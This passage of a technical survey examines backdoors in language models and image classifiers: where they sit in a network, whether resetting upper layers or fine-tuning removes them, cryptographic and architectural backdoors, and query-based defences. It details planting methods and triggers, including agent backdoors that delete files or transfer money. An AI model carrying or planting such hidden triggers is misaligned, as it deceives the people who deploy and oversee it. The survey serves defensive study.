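The top quarter of the model, eight blocks, has 1.74 billion of its 8.03 billion weights, or 22%. If the buyer also resets the output layer, which covers a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, they have another 525 million weights to retrain. A new two-class linear head on the same model would have 8,192 weights.

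A common rule of thumb for training a language model from scratch is about 20 tokens of text per weight, or some 35 billion tokens for the eight blocks. The buyer may need considerably fewer because the 24 blocks below already supply useful features, but still far more than most buyers use for fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data for comparison, they used 100 examples of at most 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 100,000 tokens.

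It is also hard to know which text to trust at this scale, because a buyer can check a thousand labelled pictures but not billions of words. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, point out that Wikipedia and published books would be harder to poison than uncurated web pages. But the Wikipedia collection they used, Wikitext-103, has only about 100 million words. General text also does not teach a model to answer questions or refuse harmful requests, so the buyer would need trusted conversations as well.

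Even with enough text, the new blocks would leave a direct path open, because they add their results to their input, as BERT's layers do. The vector after block 32 is

h₃₂ = h₂₄ + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ), with ℓ running from 25 to 32,

where a_ℓ and m_ℓ come from the attention and feed-forward parts of block ℓ. Leaving out a final rescaling step, the output layer gives token v the score u_v·h₃₂, where u_v is that token's list of output weights. If a trigger changes h₂₄ by Δ, the score changes by u_v·Δ plus whatever the new blocks add in response.

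The first 24 blocks may already have turned the trigger into features that favour the attacker's words. If so, and the buyer keeps the supplier's output layer, these features affect the scores directly, and training on clean text doesn't teach the new blocks to cancel them. Resetting the output layer would discard the old output weights u_v. But in some models, including Gemma, the output layer and the input embeddings share weights, so the buyer would have to relearn the embeddings too.

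### Language models as frozen extractors

A buyer who only needs a classifier can avoid most of this work by freezing the language model and training a small head on its features. In a generative model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the head usually takes the last token's vector as input, since it can reflect the whole text. The setup is the same as with a frozen image encoder, and the shared-features argument applies unchanged.

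A backdoor meant to change what the model writes may affect that vector differently. Kim and colleagues measured a backdoor that made Gemma-3-4B insult the user. At layer 30, the trigger moved the model's average activations by about 39 standard deviations along one direction. If a classifier received a shift that large in a direction that ordinary texts barely use, its label for triggered texts would depend mostly on the random starting weights of its head. The same is true of the toy trigger that sends every input to (0,0,10).

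But Kim and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the model's response, whereas a classifier reads the prompt. They also estimated the backdoor's direction from the last token of the prompt and removed that direction from the weights. The insult backdoor still worked every time in Gemma, but only 9% of the time in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The last prompt token is therefore a poor place to estimate the backdoor's direction in at least one of these models. These experiments don't show how a new head would label triggered texts.

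A user can also turn a language model into a classifier without training, by writing a prompt with a few labelled examples and taking the label the model predicts next. The supplier's output layer serves as the head. Kandpal and colleagues planted backdoors for four classification tasks in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. In the largest, a sentiment backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of 12 prompts the attacker had not used in training. Prompts that gave higher accuracy on clean text also tended to give higher attack success, so a user who picks the most accurate prompt is likely to strengthen the backdoor.

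### Where the backdoors lie

The experiments below edit the supplier's weights, remove parts of the network or train it further. None of them resets and retrains the upper blocks of a backdoored generative model, so they give only indirect evidence about partial retraining. The closest method is *Obliviate* (2024), a defence that zeroes or re-initialises suspicious parts of adapters, the small sets of weights that some buyers add to a frozen model, without changing the model's own blocks.

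Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, a different team from the one behind *The Platonic Defense*, located backdoors in Llama 3 8B by comparing weights. They trained pairs of models on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without, and averaged the differences between the pairs to get a typical backdoor change, p. For a suspect model, they took the difference w between its weights and those of the original clean model. The score for layer l is then

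s_l = |cos(w_l, p_l)|,

the absolute cosine similarity between the two sets of changes in that layer. The boundary is the first layer whose score is well above the average of the lowest layers and has also risen sharply from the layer before.

The boundary was at layer 4 for models fine-tuned to recognise emotions and at layer 6 for models fine-tuned on film reviews. Chen and colleagues then weakened the weight changes that resembled p in the layers from the boundary upwards, which left attack success at 6.3% and 4.4%. When they placed the boundary higher, and so edited fewer layers, more of the backdoor survived. A buyer who reset only the top eight blocks would keep about 20 of the blocks that this method treats as affected.

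In *Plato's Form*, the attackers planted most of the backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned data and one by editing the weights directly. A fine-tuned backdoor raised the signal above that of a clean model mainly in the feed-forward parts. The directly edited backdoor raised it in every part of the block, and the overall increase was about 33 times as large.

In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) studied backdoors that stay inactive until the user quantizes the model, rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory. In one test, an attacked Gemma-2B inserted the attacker's keyword into 0.07% of its answers at full precision and 80% to 93% after quantization. The attacker had fine-tuned the model to do this, then trained the behaviour away at full precision while keeping each weight within a range that would still round to the harmful value.

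Yang and colleagues replace the original weights W with W − αδ before rounding, where δ = Q(W) − W is the rounding shift and Q(W) is the rounded weights. This moves each weight away from its rounded value. If the rounded values are evenly spaced and α = 0.4, a weight 0.4 steps from its rounded value ends up 0.56 steps away, which is past the halfway point, so it rounds to the next value instead.

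Yang and colleagues applied this correction to the first, middle or last six of Gemma-2B's 18 blocks. Attack success fell sharply at an α of about 0.4 when they corrected either the first or the middle six. It fell gradually when they corrected the last six, and suppression was strongest at an α of 4, the highest value they tested. They conclude that attackers tend to encode the backdoor's decision rule in the later layers. Their measurements fit better with a backdoor that depends on all three groups, because a much smaller correction to either of the lower two groups was enough to stop it. An α of 4 also moves weights much further from their original values, which could suppress the backdoor through general damage to the blocks.

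Kim and colleagues give the clearest evidence that removing a backdoor need not involve the top of the network. Their method, NEEDLE, requires a known trigger. It finds the direction b in which the trigger shifts a layer's average activations, then changes the weights so that the layer can no longer write anything in that direction. Because b overlaps with the directions that support refusal, they take u, the part of b at right angles to those directions, and replace each output matrix W with

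W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², multiplying the new matrix by bᵀ gives zero. The matrix's outputs along the refusal directions stay the same, because u has no component along them.

Editing layers 12 to 34 of Gemma-3-4B in this way reduced the insult backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3%. Editing layers 1 to 22 instead reduced it to 0%, although the top 12 layers kept the supplier's weights. Those top layers evidently could not produce the insult without the signal from the lower layers. However, editing the lower layers reduced general ability more, with a relative loss of 3.5% on standard tests, compared with 0.2% for the upper layers.

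*Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examines backdoors present during pre-training in Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers deliberately included triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of the model into another to see which parts change the output. According to the summary in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), the attention heads that respond to the trigger are largely the same ones that normally represent the output language.

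This would be a bad case for a buyer who resets the upper blocks, because the shared-features problem applies to output languages as it does to classes. To write both French and English, the new blocks must learn to use the lower blocks' signal for the output language. If the trigger sets that signal to French below the cut, the new blocks will write French, as retraining on clean text taught them to do.

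Other studies locate backdoors at different depths. According to Bouger and colleagues, Lamparth and Reuel (2024) traced backdoors to the feed-forward parts of early layers in both toy and large language models. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B by activation patching and found the backdoor's effects concentrated in deeper layers, depending on the trigger's complexity. Bouger and colleagues also report that *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) suppressed a backdoor by removing about 3% of the attention heads. Yang and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that backdoors concentrate in the middle-to-late layers, particularly in feed-forward parts. Both accounts of the paper can be true if a few heads carry the trigger's signal to feed-forward parts that act on it.

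The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Weight comparisons show where training changed the model, including changes that may have little effect. Activation measurements show where the trigger's signal is strong, which is often well above the layer where the model first detects the trigger. Editing or removing part of the model shows whether the backdoor needs that part, and a backdoor that works in stages needs every stage, as with the critical layers of image classifiers. The planting method also matters, because fine-tuning, direct editing and pre-training can change different parts of a model.

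Together, these results give a buyer little reason to expect the whole backdoor to sit in the top quarter of the model's blocks. Resetting those blocks might still stop a backdoor that outputs an insult or a fixed piece of code, provided that no other blocks turn the trigger's signal into words. It seems less likely to stop a backdoor that switches on something the model already does, such as writing French or refusing a request.

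### What ordinary fine-tuning removed

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that 500 steps of further training on ordinary web text removed their classification backdoor, however long the attacker had trained it. Books and Wikipedia articles worked about as well. Pre-training these models had taken 400,000 steps, so further training looked like an easy remedy.

The attack method may have made the backdoor easy to remove. The attacker fine-tuned a clean pre-trained model on poisoned classification prompts, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. The penalty preserved the model's other abilities, but it also kept the backdoored model close to the clean one, which already predicted ordinary text well. Training on ordinary text may have moved the weights back toward the clean model.

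Later backdoors have been harder to remove. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) reported that some survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In a comparison from October 2026, Kim and colleagues found that the result depends greatly on the backdoor's behaviour. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B: one insulted the user, one refused harmless requests, and one inserted a secret key into computer code. Each kind had one version triggered by a nonsense word and another triggered by a line stating the current year. The attacker trained only small adapters, on 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

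Before any defence, every backdoor succeeded at least 97.5% of the time. The table gives attack success after each defence, first for the nonsense word and then for the year.

| Backdoor | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the known trigger | CROW | BD-VAX | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, Gemma | 22.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% | 15% / 0.5% | 3% / 0.5% |
| Insult, Qwen | 3.5% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 10.5% / 0.5% | 2% / 0% | 2% / 1% |
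| Refusal, Gemma | 100% / 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 24.5% / 1.5% | 96.5% / 71.5% | 0% / 6.5% |
| Refusal, Qwen | 92% / 99.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 92.5% / 93.5% | 54.5% / 3% | 11.5% / 15.5% |
| Code, Gemma | 98% / 95% | 84% / 91.5% | 2.5% / 0% | 29.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Code, Qwen | 98.5% / 99% | 85.5% / 90% | 95.5% / 87% | 74% / 33% | 0% / 0% |

Clean fine-tuning consisted of five passes over 100 ordinary instructions and answers. It removed most or all of the insult backdoors but hardly affected the others. The second method used the same 100 examples, with the trigger inserted into each prompt and the normal answer kept. It removed the refusal backdoors but left the code backdoors mostly intact, even though the defender knew the exact trigger.

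The choice of examples probably explains that failure. The code backdoor responds only when the trigger appears in a request for code, but the 100 examples were general instructions, so they taught the model to ignore the trigger where the backdoor was already inactive. A buyer who retrains upper blocks on general text could have the same problem, because that text may never activate the part of the model the attacker changed.

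The attacker also trained the backdoors differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the behaviour. The insult backdoors were trained on 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The refusal and code backdoors were trained on 3,000 and 2,000 examples respectively, including some that taught the model when not to respond to the trigger. This more precise training may have made the refusal and code backdoors harder to remove.

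CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty on sudden changes in direction between the activations of neighbouring layers. It removed most of the backdoors in Gemma but lowered scores on standard tests by an average of 14.8% relative to the backdoored model. BD-VAX trains several clean and backdoored variants of the suspect model, uses the differences between them to find suspicious components, suppresses these and fine-tunes the rest. Its results varied widely. NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success on both models and reduced general ability by less than 1%, but the defender must know the trigger. Among the defences that do not require the trigger, CROW removed the most on Gemma and BD-VAX the most on Qwen, but each still left a refusal or code backdoor working in about a quarter of cases or more.

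Chen and colleagues also used fine-tuning on clean data as a baseline, and its attack success figures make it look much more effective than it was. Over 20 combinations of data set and attack on Llama 3 8B, it reduced average attack success to 24%, but average accuracy on clean text fell from 82% to 50%. On one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 2%. Part of the drop in attack success therefore probably reflects general damage to the model. Re-initialising blocks and training them on too little text would produce the same misleading result.

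### Removing backdoors with unknown triggers

Bouger and colleagues looked for a way to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They planted eight backdoors in each of several Llama and Qwen models by continuing pre-training for 50 steps. Two backdoors changed the language of the output, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two made the model write a fixed sentence. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time by inserting it into 1% of ordinary texts without changing what followed. They tested whether the other seven triggers still worked.

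In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. The fixed sentences, however, still appeared almost every time unless the training targeted them. All the triggers were strings of three rare words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore such strings, and an attacker could use a different kind of trigger.

A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors working. It lasted 20 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that 500 steps sufficed, because the amount of text per step can vary greatly, and the models, learning rates and backdoors also differed. The control run shows that tens of millions of clean tokens may not be enough, even when the buyer trains every layer.

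To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each one changed the model. For every attention head and feed-forward part c, they measured the average change d_c in its activations on texts with a given trigger. The distance between two removals i and j is

Σ_c |d_{i,c} − d_{j,c}|.

When removing one backdoor changed the model in nearly the same pattern as directly removing another, the second backdoor usually stopped working too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the distance between the two patterns of change and the second backdoor's remaining attack success averaged 0.93. The correlation may overstate the connection because the data include successive steps of the same training runs, during which both quantities tend to fall. The distance also reflects only the size of the changes, so two removals could change the same parts by equal amounts in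 different directions and still have a distance of zero.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on agents, models that act by calling tools such as email or banking software. Their backdoors made Qwen3-8B take actions such as deleting a file or transferring money in response to features such as a place name, a range of network addresses or formal language. The defender, who did not know the original backdoor, planted a second one and then trained the model to ignore the second trigger.

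Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. (The share is approximate because the outcomes listed for the survivors add up to only 44, or 38% of 115.) Some of the survivors kept working, fully or in part, while in others the original trigger now set off the defender's action. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the survivors. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action.

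Models with several original backdoors were harder to clean. When two to four were planted together, adding a new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Even when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, attacks using the other backdoors still succeeded at least 5% of the time in 8 of 60 tests. A buyer who confirmed that one backdoor was gone could therefore still have a model with another.

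Huang and colleagues also examined one cleaned model with a method that translates the activations at each layer into the words they make more likely. The model behaved normally when it received the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared at intermediate layers. This is a single example, and similar words had appeared in the backdoored model even without the trigger, so they are not a reliable sign of a remaining backdoor. The result is consistent with the finding that image classifiers can keep traces of a trigger after cleaning. Kim and colleagues list relearning after removal as a question for future work.

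### Backdoors present from pre-training

Nearly all these attackers started with a clean model and changed it briefly, by training adapters, fine-tuning or continuing pre-training for a few dozen steps. This suits research budgets and realistically represents someone who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result. It also means a clean version with nearly the same weights exists. A buyer who can get that version from a trusted source can compare the two, as *Plato's Form* does, or fine-tune the clean one instead.

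If a backdoor enters through the pre-training data, the buyer has no clean version of the model to go back to. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow, so an attacker with little access might be able to plant enough of them even in a collection of trillions of tokens. The model also learns the trigger alongside everything else, so the trigger can more easily become part of abilities that the buyer wants to keep, as the language heads in Gaperon suggest.

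Such backdoors can still be removed. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Bouger and colleagues found that training against either the French or the German trigger also removed the other. Training against a lower-case backdoor that they had added later weakened both. But this training used texts that contained a trigger, so the results don't show whether ordinary text would have been enough. Gaperon's original backdoors also only switch the language, which is one of the easier behaviours to suppress indirectly in Llama. A backdoor inserted during pre-training that produced a fixed sentence or a harmful tool call might respond differently.

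## Backdoors that no retraining of upper layers can remove

A supplier can use cryptography to build a first layer that looks completely normal but lets the supplier reverse the answer of any simple linear classifier the buyer trains on top. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for one simple kind of network, under the standard assumption that computers cannot solve certain problems quickly. Later work extends parts of the result to deep networks. Separate research hides the trigger detector in the network's code, where it remains even if the buyer trains the network from scratch.

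### A first layer of random waves

The construction uses random Fourier features, a technique that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. An input x is a list of d numbers, and feature i is

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i·x + r_i)).

Here g_i is a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and r_i is a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature is a wave across the space of inputs, with a random direction and frequency. Training leaves g_i and r_i fixed and fits only a weight w_i for each feature. The sign of Σ w_i φ_i(x) gives the yes-or-no answer. The random layer is thus a frozen extractor, and the weights form a linear head on top of it.

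A dishonest supplier picks a secret list of d numbers, s. It then draws each g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which g_i·s always falls very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. The supplier leaves everything else unchanged, including the data and the training of the head.

### How the secret shift reverses every feature

To activate the backdoor, the supplier adds s to the input. Let θ_i = 2π(g_i·x + r_i), so that φ_i(x) = cos θ_i, and let g_i·s = k_i + ½ + e_i, where k_i is a whole number and e_i a tiny error. Then

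φ_i(x + s) = cos(θ_i + 2πk_i + π + 2πe_i) = −cos(θ_i + 2πe_i) ≈ −φ_i(x).

The k_i whole turns leave the cosine unchanged, and the remaining half turn reverses its sign. For example, if g_i·x + r_i = 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π) = 0.81. If g_i·s = 2.5, the feature for the shifted input is cos(5.2π) = −0.81.

The shift s approximately negates every feature at once, so Σ w_i φ_i(x + s) ≈ −Σ w_i φ_i(x) for every choice of weights. If a buyer re-initialises the head and trains it on any amount of trusted data, the shift still reverses its answer. The proof's one condition on the head is that it must not score ordinary inputs so close to zero that the small errors e_i decide the sign.

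Unlike a latent backdoor, this one needs no target class. With several classes and no biases, the shift flips the sign of every class score, so the class that scored lowest now scores highest. The supplier can change the label but cannot freely choose the new one.

In one version of the construction, the shift changes only 100 of 10,000 input numbers, by about 2 each. But anyone who sees an input before and after the shift can easily copy the backdoor, by subtracting the original input from the shifted one to get s and then adding s to any other input.

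### Why inspecting the weights does not help

Honest lists g_i form a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The dishonest ones form almost the same cloud, but cut into thin parallel slices perpendicular to s. In the example above, the slices are 0.05 apart and the cloud has a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who knows s can compute g_i·s and see the half-odd numbers. The slices blur together when viewed from other directions, and there are far too many directions to try.

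Goldwasser and colleagues relate the search for s to continuous learning with errors. In this problem, an algorithm receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of normal random numbers. It must tell whether the z values are random numbers between 0 and 1 or the fractional parts of γ(y·u) plus a little noise, for a secret direction u and a large constant γ. Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that an efficient solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, the regular grids of points used in much post-quantum cryptography. Keeping only the pairs with z close to ½ produces the slices. An efficient test that distinguished dishonest networks from honest ones, even with access to all the weights and training data, would therefore break the assumption that continuous learning with errors is hard.

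The guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as d grows and gives no security level for a particular network. Changing fewer input numbers also weakens the guarantee, because a shift of 100 numbers relies on a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that someone without s can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (small input changes that alter the answer) than the backdoor provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner less of an advantage than the proof might suggest.

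The first layer of this particular network contains nothing learned, so a buyer can remove the backdoor simply by drawing new random numbers for that layer and training a new head on top. A client who outsources the training could supply the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. Checking only that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data would miss the backdoor.

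### Biases and non-linear heads

The proof covers linear heads without a bias. With a bias β, an input whose features contribute u scores u + β before the shift and −u + β after it, so the label changes only if |u| > |β|. With β = 0.5, an input with u = 2 goes from 2.5 to −1.5 and changes label, while one with u = 0.3 goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and keeps its label. To protect most inputs, the bias would have to outweigh their features and so give them all the same label, which would make the head inaccurate unless one class is very common.

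A non-linear head can defeat this particular shift. If the buyer squares every feature and trains a linear head on the squares, adding s has no effect, since (−φ_i)² = φ_i². But the supplier can add s/2 instead. This moves each angle by an odd number of quarter turns, which changes cos²θ_i into sin²θ_i = 1 − cos²θ_i and reverses the answer again, apart from a constant that acts like a bias.

A head with several ReLU layers has no such symmetry. Its input after the shift is −φ(x), which ordinary data probably never produce, so clean training does not determine its output there. Whether the shift changes the label depends on the head.

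### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

In a separate result, Goldwasser and colleagues consider a buyer who fine-tunes the whole network. Each unit in the network outputs 1 if its weighted input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The supplier takes any such network, backdoored or not, places three copies side by side, and adds a final unit that outputs the majority vote. The new network is about three times as large and gives exactly the same answers.

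Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Slightly changing one weight of the final unit makes no difference either, because the three votes always agree. The gradient of the output, and of any loss computed from it, is therefore zero with respect to every weight. Gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, whatever data the buyer uses and however many steps they take.

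The theorem covers only changes to one weight at a time, so random noise added to all the weights could alter two votes at once. Weight decay would also change the weights, because it depends directly on their values. Even without the copies, threshold units have a zero gradient almost everywhere, so developers rarely train them with gradient descent, and a buyer who tried would notice that the loss never changed. Replacing the final unit with a trainable one would let the top of the network learn again, but all three frozen copies would still pass the backdoored answer up to it.

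Their backdoor based on digital signatures (strings that only the holder of a secret key can compute) persists in a more natural way. The supplier adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest and, if so, overrides the network's answer. The buyer's data contain no valid signatures, so fine-tuning leaves the circuit unchanged, as it did the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues found. But nobody without the key can feasibly find an input that activates this circuit.

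This backdoor resists tests that query the network but not inspection of the weights, where the circuit is visible. The override also sits at the top of the network, so a buyer who re-initialised the upper layers would remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the random-features backdoor can survive gradient descent on the first layer.

### A deep network on a rigged first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues came closer to the networks that buyers use. Their first layer is a frozen random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and the supplier or buyer can train the later layers almost freely. The supplier picks a random list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the rows of A from the normal distribution on condition that each row's product with z is close to zero. So

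A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

By the shared-features argument, later layers of any depth then give almost the same output for x and x + z, unless they amplify tiny differences enormously. The remedy of redrawing A also takes more computation here, because the buyer then has to retrain every layer above it.

This backdoor gives the supplier less control than most. The supplier can use the key z to produce collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, but cannot use it to choose a label. Someone with the key could alter an input substantially without a monitoring system detecting the change. Under lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find collisions nearly as close.

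The guarantee of secrecy is unusually strong because it holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. The honest and dishonest networks differ statistically by at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so any such test has only a small advantage when m is much smaller than n. In the demonstration on clothing pictures, however, n was 784 and m was 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57 and the guarantee nearly meaningless. A linear classifier on that network's outputs reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

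In another test, with n = 100 and m = 30, the planted z gave an Az of length 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three search methods was 0.13. The researchers note that the statistical guarantee no longer holds for values this small, but they think efficient tests would still fail.

### Undetectable backdoors that a new head should remove

Two papers from May 2026 put related backdoors into ordinary trained image classifiers. Both change only the top of the network, which makes the backdoors hard to detect but unlikely to survive retraining of the upper layers.

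In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor by adding noise and random multiples of a secret direction with few non-zero entries to the weights of the fully connected layers. They prove that telling the backdoored network from one with only the noise is as hard as sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding such a direction in noisy data. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target label before and after a buyer fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 passes on a few hundred clean pictures. The last column gives the same trigger's success rate on a network without the backdoor.

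| Data and network | Backdoored | After fine-tuning | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 99.5% | Above 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 99.6% | Above 99% | 18.6% |
| House numbers, ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| House numbers, vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
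| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning was unreliable because it started from the attacker's weights. Choudhary and colleagues do not report re-initialising those layers. Since the attack leaves the encoder untouched, re-initialising them would discard everything the attacker changed, and the attack's success rate should fall to roughly the level in the last column. The trigger can still shift the features of a clean encoder, which probably explains the 28.6% for house numbers.

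*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that strengthens a direction the network already uses to separate two classes. The finished attack alters only the output layer. The researchers conjecture, without proving it, that the backdoor is undetectable. A backdoored ResNet18 classified ships with the trigger as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean network. For cars and trucks in a vision transformer, the figures were 95% and 91%. A new output layer would remove what the attacker added, but in the vision transformer that was only 4 percentage points.

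Both attacks need a supplier who edits the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only choose the labels of poisoned training data cannot get this kind of protection. If training on labelled examples can install a rule for which inputs count as triggered, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by the same training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. This result is of limited use to a buyer, who usually has no examples of triggered inputs and who would still have to remove the behaviour after reconstructing the rule.

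For language models, the strongest constructions are still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe work by Kalavasis and colleagues that hides backdoors in language models by obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it computes. The method is extremely slow, and even the honest models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits.

### Trigger detectors in the architecture

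A trigger detector can also be part of the network's code. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* adds a connection to AlexNet from the raw picture to a point just before the first fully connected layer. This connection applies a fixed formula with no trainable weights. In the first version, pixel values p run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the formula computes (e^p − 1)^10. A white pixel gives about 224, and a black or light grey one about 0.01. The network then takes the smallest value in each 3 × 3 block, so only a solid white block gives a large number. It adds the result to the features.

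White patches are common in photographs, so an improved version responds to a small checkerboard instead, by multiplying the output of a white-pixel detector by that of a black-pixel detector. Without the trigger, it adds almost nothing. Training on data without the trigger therefore proceeds normally and does not push the weights to adjust to the detector.

In a backdoored VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the checkerboard trigger cut accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is chance level. In an unmodified network, it cut accuracy from 81.4% to 77.8%. The researchers then re-initialised every weight in the backdoored network and trained it on photographs of 12 celebrities. The trigger still reduced accuracy to about chance, and one retrained network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The same retraining completely removed two backdoors stored in weights.

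As with the toy trigger that sends every input to (0,0,10), the attacker cannot choose the resulting label. Choosing it would require connections that treat the output classes differently. The detector also needs a path to the output that training cannot block. The researchers used an automated search to design backdoored architectures from standard components, and fine-tuning removed all the realistic backdoors within a few passes.

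A buyer can avoid the problem by loading the supplier's weights into their own copy of the architecture. The detector has no weights, so the copy should lose nothing useful. This works for a standard design such as VGG-11, but a buyer of a new design may have only the supplier's code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting networks with a direct connection from the input to the late layers.

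Later attacks target language models. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) adds a module that detects a trigger and injects noise, and reports that it survives fine-tuning and retraining. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes architectural changes that break the separation between users whose requests a server processes together, so an attacker can influence another user's output.

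People seem to be poor at spotting such code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a small study in which 14 participants compared clean and backdoored implementations of two models. Before any warning, 8 preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL and 10 preferred that of BLIP. After the researchers told them that a backdoor might be present, one participant found it in Qwen3-VL and nobody found it in BLIP. Several marked harmless code as suspicious instead.

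Automated tools may do better, but their performance is hard to measure. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream benchmark that marks which parts of a network's structure are malicious.

### Defences that change the input

Since some backdoors may be impossible to find, Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that does not look for them. The buyer runs the network on many copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs, which lie between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averages for two inputs x and y differ by at most about 3.84‖x − y‖/σ for any network, backdoored or not, so changing an input by much less than σ barely changes the average. More noise lowers accuracy, and the proof that the loss of accuracy stays small assumes that the correct answer changes slowly as the input changes.

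This bound limits changes in the average output, but the label can still change. In the random-features network, adding s also reverses the answer for every noisy copy of the input, so the average changes from a to −a. When σ is large, the bound therefore requires a to be close to zero. Averaging cannot recover the correct label here, though the buyer could treat an average near zero as a sign not to rely on the answer. A supplier who knows σ can also plan a larger shift.

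*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably weaken or remove backdoors using only queries to the model. The methods use random self-reducibility, which means computing the answer for one input from the answers for other, random inputs. For example, if the correct answers followed a linear function, the buyer could pick a random r, query the model at x + r and at r, and subtract the second answer from the first. If r were spread widely enough, neither query would reveal whether x contained a trigger. The guarantees require the true answers to have a suitable structure that the buyer knows in advance, and no comparable formula is available for recognising what a photograph shows.
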